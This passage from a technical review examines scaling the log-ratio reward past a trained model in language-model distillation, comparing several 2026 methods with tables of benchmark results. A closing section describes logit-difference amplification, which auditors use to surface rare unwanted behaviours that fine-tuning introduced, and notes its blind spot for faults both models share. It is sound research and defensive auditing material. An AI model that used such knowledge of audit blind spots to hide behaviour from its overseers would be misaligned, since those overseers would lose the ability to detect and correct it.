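The ratio was also weaker on text that neither model represents well. On spam text messages, Llama-7B's ratio scored 0.87, compared with 0.96 for the plain log-probability. Zhang and colleagues note that spammers misspell words on purpose to get past filters, so the messages differ from the natural language that a pre-trained model covers. For such improbable text, the log-ratio is a small difference between two large log-probabilities. If these are −1,000 and −990, a 1 per cent error in either is about as large as the log-ratio itself. Both log-probabilities are computed exactly, but neither model had much training data that would make them meaningful for such text.

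When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the pre-trained side of the ratio on examples of spam, the score rose from 0.87 to 1.00. The form of the ratio and the odd spelling of the messages had not changed, so most of the error came from the missing data. In the paraphrase experiment, an explicit model learned the right rule from the same eight answers, so the error came from the form of the reward, and more data would not necessarily help. The effect of low probability under both models is harder to isolate, because such text is usually also missing from the training data. The main results of these studies do not sort answers by their probability under the two models, although computing a log-ratio already requires both probabilities.

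## What happens when the log-ratio is scaled up past the trained model?

If the log-ratio measures what training changed, multiplying it by a number above 1 should move a model further in the same direction. Several groups tried this in 2026, mostly to make a student model outperform its teacher. A factor of about 1.25 helped in some settings and did serious damage in others.

### The extrapolated target

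Let $\pi_T$ be the trained model (in distillation, the teacher) and $w=\pi_T/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ its density ratio. *Reward extrapolation* multiplies the log-ratio by a factor $\lambda>1$, which gives the target

$$\pi_\lambda(y|x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,w^\lambda}{Z_\lambda(x)}=\frac{\pi_T(y|x)^\lambda\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)^{1-\lambda}}{Z_\lambda(x)}.$$

Scaling the log-ratio by $\lambda$ gives the reference model at $\lambda=0$ and the trained model at $\lambda=1$. If the trained model is the exact optimum for some reward, extrapolating past $\lambda=1$ works like resetting the reference model and has the same effect as dividing the penalty weight $\beta$ by $\lambda$. In the toy problem with outputs A, B and C, the average reward rises from 0.82 at $\lambda=1$ to 1.07 at $\lambda=1.25$ and 2.07 at $\lambda=2$.

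The normaliser is the $\lambda$-th moment of the density ratio under the reference model:

$$Z_\lambda(x)=\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[w^\lambda]=e^{(\lambda-1)D_\lambda(\pi_T\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}.$$

Here $D_\lambda$ is the *Rényi divergence* of order $\lambda$, which approaches the KL divergence as $\lambda$ approaches 1 and gives more weight to large ratios as $\lambda$ grows. At $\lambda=2$ the normaliser is the second moment of the ratio under the reference model, which equals 1 plus the chi-squared divergence.

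Suppose the reference model gives some output a probability of $10^{-6}$, the teacher gives it $10^{-4}$, and the two models nearly agree on everything else. The output's unnormalised weight is $10^{-6}\times100^\lambda$, which is 0.01 at $\lambda=2$ and 1 at $\lambda=3$. Since everything else has a total weight of about 1, this output gets about half of the target's probability at $\lambda=3$.

| $\lambda$ | Share of the rare output | Probability of C in the toy problem | KL of target from teacher, long answers |
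|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 1.25 | 0.0003 | 0.20 | 1.25 |
| 1.5 | 0.001 | 0.31 | 5 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.59 | 20 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.93 | 80 |

The last column assumes that the teacher's KL divergence from its reference model is 20 nats and that the log-ratio is normally distributed, as for long answers with many small changes. The target's KL divergence from the teacher is then $(\lambda-1)^2$ times the teacher's divergence from the reference. At $\lambda=1.25$ the target is still close to the teacher, which has been trained and tested. At $\lambda=2$ the target is as far beyond the teacher as the teacher is beyond the reference, and the teacher would almost never produce the target's typical outputs.

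### Distillation with the log-ratio as the reward

On-policy distillation minimises $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_T)$ on the student's own answers. Yang and colleagues obtain their generalised version (G-OPD) by adding and subtracting $\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, which turns this into maximising

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_T(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\right]-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

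Ordinary distillation is therefore KL-regularised training with the log-ratio as the reward and $\beta=1$. Multiplying the reward by $\lambda$ makes $\pi_\lambda$ the optimum. In the code, each sampled token $y_t$ gets the training signal

$$A_t=\log\frac{\pi_T(y_t)}{\pi_\theta(y_t)}+(\lambda-1)\log\frac{\pi_T(y_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t)},$$

where every probability is conditional on the text so far. The first term pulls the student towards the teacher, and the second pushes it past.

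This signal leaves out a token's effect on later tokens, so the training target is a separate extrapolated distribution for each next token, with its own normaliser, rather than $\pi_\lambda$ over whole answers. The two targets are the same at $\lambda=1$, where every normaliser is 1, but differ at other values.

Yang and colleagues distilled their mathematics and code teachers back into Qwen3-4B, the model both came from, with seven values of $\lambda$ from 0 to 1.5. Between 0 and 1, accuracy and answer length rose steadily from the student's level to the teacher's. The student did better than the teacher at 1.25, but at 1.5 training could become unstable and scores fell. The table gives average accuracy over four sets of competition problems for mathematics and three benchmarks for code.

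| Setting | Student before | Teacher | $\lambda=1$ | $\lambda=1.25$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 15.4 | 46.0 | 46.5 | 48.0 |
| Code | 52.4 | 61.2 | 60.8 | 62.1 |
| Mathematics, both teachers merged | 15.4 | 46.0 | 46.4 | 47.7 |
| Code, both teachers merged | 52.4 | 61.2 | 60.6 | 62.0 |
| Mathematics, longer-trained teacher | 15.4 | 51.9 | 51.7 | 52.2 |
| Code, longer-trained teacher | 52.4 | 63.1 | 62.9 | 64.3 |
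| Mathematics, 30B teacher | 15.4 | 59.7 | 42.6 | 45.3 |

To test whether the student outperformed its mathematics teacher only because the teacher was undertrained, Yang and colleagues gave the teacher another 100 steps of reinforcement learning. The teacher then scored 46.9, below the student's 48.0 after 50 steps of distillation. With teachers trained for 1,200 steps, the gain from scaling up the log-ratio, compared with ordinary distillation, shrank to 0.5 points in mathematics but stayed at 1.4 in code.

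The theory applies only loosely to these teachers, because Yang and colleagues trained the original pair with a KL weight of zero, so no finite $\beta$ connects the teachers' log-ratios to the correctness reward. The log-ratio is still *a* reward under which the teacher is optimal, but increasing it is not guaranteed to produce more correct answers. Yang and colleagues suspect that at a scale of 1.5 the student exploits tokens whose log-ratio is very large because of bias.

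### Four pairs on which scaling failed

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Teacher Is a Direction, Not a Destination*, tested the same method at $\lambda=1.25$ on four pairs of a base model and a version trained by reinforcement learning. On all four, its average score over three sets of competition problems and three training runs was below the teacher's. Their alternative, RIDE, extrapolates the network's internal states instead of its output probabilities.

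| Pair | Student before | Teacher | Distillation, $\lambda=1$ | Log-ratio, $\lambda=1.25$ | RIDE, $\lambda=1.25$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 39.0 | 55.3 | 52.9 | 49.9 | 56.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 62.8 | 65.6 | 59.2 | 48.8 | 66.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.0 | 13.0 | 1.1 | 7.0 | 13.3 |
| Phi-4-mini | 15.1 | 18.0 | 12.9 | 12.2 | 18.3 |

They attribute the losses to sampling noise. The training signal uses one sampled token at each position, so it varies with the token drawn. Let $\ell$ be the log-ratio of student to teacher at that token and $\rho$ the log-ratio of teacher to reference. The variance of the signal is

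$$\mathrm{Var}(\ell)+(\lambda-1)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\rho)-2(\lambda-1)\,\mathrm{Cov}(\ell,\rho).$$

As the student approaches the teacher, the first and last terms vanish, but the middle one remains. On the R1-Distill pair, the measured variance was $0.0096-0.0421(\lambda-1)+0.153(\lambda-1)^2$, so it was 12.6 times as large at $\lambda=2$ as at $\lambda=1$.

The formula is right, but it does not explain the result at $\lambda=1.25$. As $\lambda$ rises above 1, the covariance term at first lowers the variance, which reaches its minimum near 1.14 and stays below its value at $\lambda=1$ until about 1.275. At 1.25 the signal was slightly less noisy than in ordinary distillation, yet the student lost three points. In a sweep with one run per value, $\lambda=1.5$ had about three times the noise of ordinary distillation and scored 50.5, a little above the 49.9 at 1.25. Noise and damage clearly increase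 together only at $\lambda=2$, where the score fell to 46.2.

RIDE computes the teacher's internal state $h_T$ and the base model's state $h_B$ at every layer for the same text, and trains the student's states towards

$$h_T+(\lambda-1)(h_T-h_B).$$

The target doesn't depend on which token comes next, so this source of noise disappears. Because token scores are linear in the last internal state, the RIDE target at that layer gives the extrapolated token scores. RIDE therefore trains toward nearly the same outputs but also constrains the earlier layers, along with directions in the last layer that barely affect the scores.

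RIDE also works only in a narrow range of scaling factors. On the R1-Distill pair, factors from 1.15 to 1.35 beat matching the teacher's states exactly, while 1.5 and 2 did worse. On three of the four pairs, RIDE's lead over the teacher is smaller than the typical difference between training runs. Replacing $h_T-h_B$ with a random vector of the same length scored 55.0 on the R1-Distill pair, compared with 54.5 for exact matching and 56.4 for RIDE, so part of the gain may not depend on the direction.

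### What could reconcile the two results

In the experiments of Li, Chen and colleagues, ordinary distillation also failed. On three of the four pairs it left the student worse than before training, whereas in Yang and colleagues' runs with same-sized teachers it roughly reproduced the teacher. On Llama, scaling the log-ratio improved on ordinary distillation, from 1.1 to 7.0. Something in the training set-up probably did harm at every $\lambda$.

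Batch size is the most obvious possible explanation. Yang and colleagues used 1,024 answers per training step and stopped after 50 steps with same-sized teachers. Li, Chen and colleagues used 16 answers per step for 500 steps, with the same peak learning rate. Averaging over 1/64 as many answers makes the noise in each step about eight times as large if the answers are independent. Yang and colleagues also report that more prompts per step gave smoother convergence and that longer training could hurt generalisation. In Li, Chen and colleagues' sweep, the runs at $\lambda = 1.25$ and $1.5$ peaked by step 150 and then declined. Neither paper varies batch size and $\lambda$ together, so this explanation is untested.

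A small gap between teacher and student is a less convincing explanation, although Li, Chen and colleagues emphasise it. Scaling hurt with their R1-Distill teacher, which was 16 points better than its base model, but helped with Yang and colleagues' code teacher, which was only 9 points better.

Sun, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *REOPD*, repeated Yang and colleagues' set-up with the large batches and 50 steps. In mathematics, $\lambda=1.25$ again scored higher than ordinary distillation (47.5 against 46.3). In code it scored lower (61.7 against 62.6), and the best value was $\lambda=1.5$, with 63.6. Another group has therefore reproduced the mathematics gain, but a factor chosen for one task doesn't reliably work for another.

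Answer length can also decide whether extrapolation seems to work. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) first studied formatted lists in *The Extrapolation Cliff in On-Policy Distillation of Near-Deterministic Structured Outputs*. In a later revision, retitled *ErrOPD*, they added mathematics runs with Yang and colleagues' training code, distilling a 4-billion-parameter teacher into a 1.7-billion-parameter student for 30 steps. They evaluated the same checkpoints with two limits on answer length.

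| $\lambda$ | Accuracy, 16K-token limit | Answers cut off | Accuracy, 32K-token limit | Answers cut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.3 | 35.3% | 39.6 | 0.1% |
| 1.25 | 36.7 | 53.1% | 43.6 | 0.4% |
| 1.5 | 34.6 | 62.8% | 45.4 | 1.7% |
| 2 | 32.1 | 71.1% | 45.4 | 3.9% |

Larger factors look harmful at the shorter limit, which Yang and colleagues also used, but at the longer limit the same models improve up to $\lambda=1.5$ and then level off. The extra accuracy requires many more tokens, and the comparison doesn't show how well ordinary distillation could do with equally long answers. Answer length probably explains only part of the failure on the R1-Distill pair, where the mean length during training grew only from about 7,000 tokens at $\lambda=1$ to 7,400 at 1.25.

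A large factor can lower the score even when the token limit is generous. In *D^2-OPD*, Fang, Wang and Pei (2026) distilled Qwen3-8B into a 4-billion-parameter base model with a limit of almost 32,000 tokens. Ordinary distillation, run with the scaled method's code at $\lambda=1$, scored 26.1. The score rose to 32.1 at $\lambda=1.25$ and fell to 23.3 at $\lambda=2$. At $\lambda=1.25$, the method beat their standard distillation baseline by 4.5 and 5.8 points in two settings and lost by 5.1 in a third. In the third setting, the teacher's earlier checkpoint was unavailable, so the log-ratio used the student's own checkpoint and also reflected differences due to model size. Each score comes from a single training run.

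### Errors that grow with the factor

The first version of the *Extrapolation Cliff* paper predicted a sharp threshold in $\lambda$. The task was to score eight product reviews and return the scores as a list in JSON, a strict data format. At most positions in the list only one token is correct, and the teacher gives it a probability of about 0.9993. Extrapolation sharpens this distribution further. Li, Jiang and colleagues calculated that at a $\lambda$ between 1.18 and 1.28, the sharpened target would pass a limit set by the clipping of importance weights in training. In their runs with a 1.7-billion-parameter student, the share of valid lists collapsed between 1.15 and 1.25.

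The revision gives a different cause, an empty reasoning block that the training code had inserted into the prompts and that the models had not seen during fine-tuning. With these prompts, the teacher left out the list's opening bracket in 22 per cent of its samples, and the student already did so in 5 per cent. Extrapolation amplified this error. One of ten runs collapsed at $\lambda=1.25$, two of ten at 1.4 and all three at 2. None collapsed with the correct prompts. The sharp drop reported originally is therefore good evidence that scaling can magnify a teacher's faults, but weak evidence for a general upper limit on $\lambda$.

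Scaling up the log-ratio amplifies mistakes that became more common in training as well as improvements, because the log-ratio contains no information about whether a change was an improvement. Suppose the reference model makes a certain mistake in 1 per cent of its answers and the teacher makes it in 20 per cent. The odds of the mistake in the target are the teacher's odds to the power $\lambda$ times the reference's odds to the power $1-\lambda$, so the mistake makes up 36 per cent of the target at $\lambda=1.25$, 47 per cent at 1.4 and 86 per cent at 2.

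Li, Jiang and colleagues tested this with a teacher they had trained to end its list one item early in about 19 per cent of samples. When the student initially made the same error in 1.3 per cent of samples, ordinary distillation raised its error rate by 19.8 percentage points, to about the teacher's level. At $\lambda=1.4$ the error rate rose by 48.1 percentage points, slightly more than the formula predicts.

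Students that almost never made the error at the start behaved differently. Within 42 training steps, neither $\lambda=1$ nor $\lambda=1.4$ passed it on, apart from one run with the smallest student, although the error made up most of the target at 1.4. On-policy training can only reinforce tokens that the student samples. The average push on a token's score is

$$\pi_\theta(v)\,\big(A(v)-\bar A\big),$$

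where $A(v)$ is the training signal for token $v$ and $\bar A$ is its average over the student's tokens. If the student gives the token a probability of $10^{-6}$, the push is tiny even when the log-ratio is large. Rare outputs can therefore dominate the extrapolated target long before they appear in the student. This protection can wear off. In runs five times as long at $\lambda=1$, three of eight Qwen3 students acquired the error.

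Fang and colleagues found another sign that students stop well short of their targets. As a baseline, they used the method from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, whose target multiplies the student's starting distribution by a power of the teacher's ratio. With the power fixed at 100, the target should put almost all its probability on the tokens with the largest ratios. The student still scored 32.2, against 27.6 for ordinary distillation. A factor that works in a short run may therefore work because the run ends before the student gets close to the target.

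### Limiting the factor locally

A single $\lambda$ multiplies every log-ratio equally, whether it is reliable or not. Fang and colleagues prove that an error that is negligible on average under the teacher can still dominate the target. Suppose a group of tokens has a total probability of one in a million under the teacher, and the log-ratio overrates them by 13.8 nats. The root-mean-square error under the teacher is only 0.014 nats, but at $\lambda=2$ these tokens receive half of the target's probability. At $\lambda=1.25$ the same effect would require an error of 55 nats, which helps explain why small factors are much safer.

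D²-OPD limits the KL divergence of the target from the teacher at each position, however large the log-ratio is. With a limit of 1 nat, the one-in-a-million tokens can receive at most 12 per cent of the probability. The method also mixes in the log-ratio of the teacher to the student's starting point, and considers only the teacher's 16 most likely tokens at each position. It computes its loss exactly over those tokens, so it avoids the noise of sampling a single token without having to use internal states.

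With extrapolation, the method scored 47.2 on the Qwen3-8B pair, compared with 34.2 without it. Removing the KL limit and its penalty lowered the score only to 42.7, even though the scaling factor could then reach 10,000. Keeping only 16 tokens had probably already removed most of the danger. Without the teacher's earlier checkpoint, loosening the KL limit from 1 to 16 nats raised the score from 43.2 to 48.5, so a tight limit can also restrict useful extrapolation.

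Sun and colleagues vary the factor from token to token. Their method, REOPD, extrapolates less where student and teacher disagree about the sampled token. If the teacher's probability is about 10 per cent higher than the student's, the token gets only about half of the available extrapolation, while the ordinary pull towards the teacher stays at full strength. REOPD scored 47.7 in mathematics and 63.5 in code, against 47.5 and 63.6 for the best fixed factor on each task. Its advantage is that developers do not have to search for a new factor for each task. But the two models can agree and both be wrong, and REOPD does not reduce extrapolation for errors they share.

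### Extrapolating without further training

Developers can also extrapolate a model they already have. ExPO, an earlier method, does this with the weights. If $\theta_0$ are the weights before training and $\theta_1$ those after, it uses

$$\theta_1+\alpha(\theta_1-\theta_0).$$

When the weight changes are small enough that the token scores respond linearly, ExPO approximately gives the extrapolated next-token distributions with $\lambda=1+\alpha$. Yang and colleagues tried the recommended $\alpha$ values of 0.25 and 0.5. With one teacher, ExPO scored 45.8 in mathematics and 61.0 in code, each 0.2 points below the teacher. When they first averaged the weights of both teachers, it scored 45.0 in mathematics and 62.6 in code, where scaled distillation scored 62.0. ExPO needs no training, but its result is harder to control because a single number, $\alpha$, changes every weight at once and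 the linear approximation fails for larger steps.

Two older methods, emulated fine-tuning from 2023 and proxy tuning from 2024, apply one pair's ratio to a different model while it generates text. Each next-token distribution is proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{large}}\cdot\frac{\pi_{\text{small, tuned}}}{\pi_{\text{small, base}}}.$$

Both methods thus combine the effect of fine-tuning a small model with the knowledge of a large one. They usually scale the small models' log-ratio by 1, so neither has to extrapolate beyond the small model's own change. They can still go wrong on tokens that have a high probability under the large model and a very low one under the small model. Suppose the large model gives the correct token a probability of 0.9, while fine-tuning happened to lower the small model's probability for it from $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-5}$ and left the alternatives almost unchanged. The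 combined model then gives the correct token a probability of only 0.47. The drop has almost no effect on the small model's own predictions, so its training does little to prevent it.

*Logit-difference amplification* uses the same arithmetic to look for unwanted behaviour. A logit is a token's score before the model converts it to a probability. At each position, the auditor takes the fine-tuned model's logits and adds $\alpha$ times their difference from the original model's. This again extrapolates with $\lambda=1+\alpha$. The tendency of rare outputs to take over is useful here. If fine-tuning raised a behaviour from one answer in a million to one in 10,000, an auditor would need about 10,000 ordinary samples to see it once. If a single token decides whether the behaviour occurs, about 100 samples are enough at $\lambda=2$, and about two at $\lambda=3$.

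The distillation runs with the faulty teacher show a similar effect in a trained model. At $\lambda=1$, the student that began with the error in 1.3 per cent of its samples made it in a fifth of its random samples, but still produced valid lists 98.8 per cent of the time when it always chose the most likely token. At $\lambda=1.4$, it produced valid lists only 43.5 per cent of the time under the same test.

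Amplification cannot reveal a fault that both models share, because their logits do not differ. It can also produce text that the fine-tuned model would never write. If the fine-tuned model is 20 nats from its reference, a typical long answer sampled at $\lambda=2$ is about $e^{20}$, or 500 million, times less likely under the fine-tuned model than under the amplified one. The auditor can calculate the fine-tuned model's probability for the exact text, but this is only a lower bound on how often the behaviour occurs, because the model could express it in many other words.
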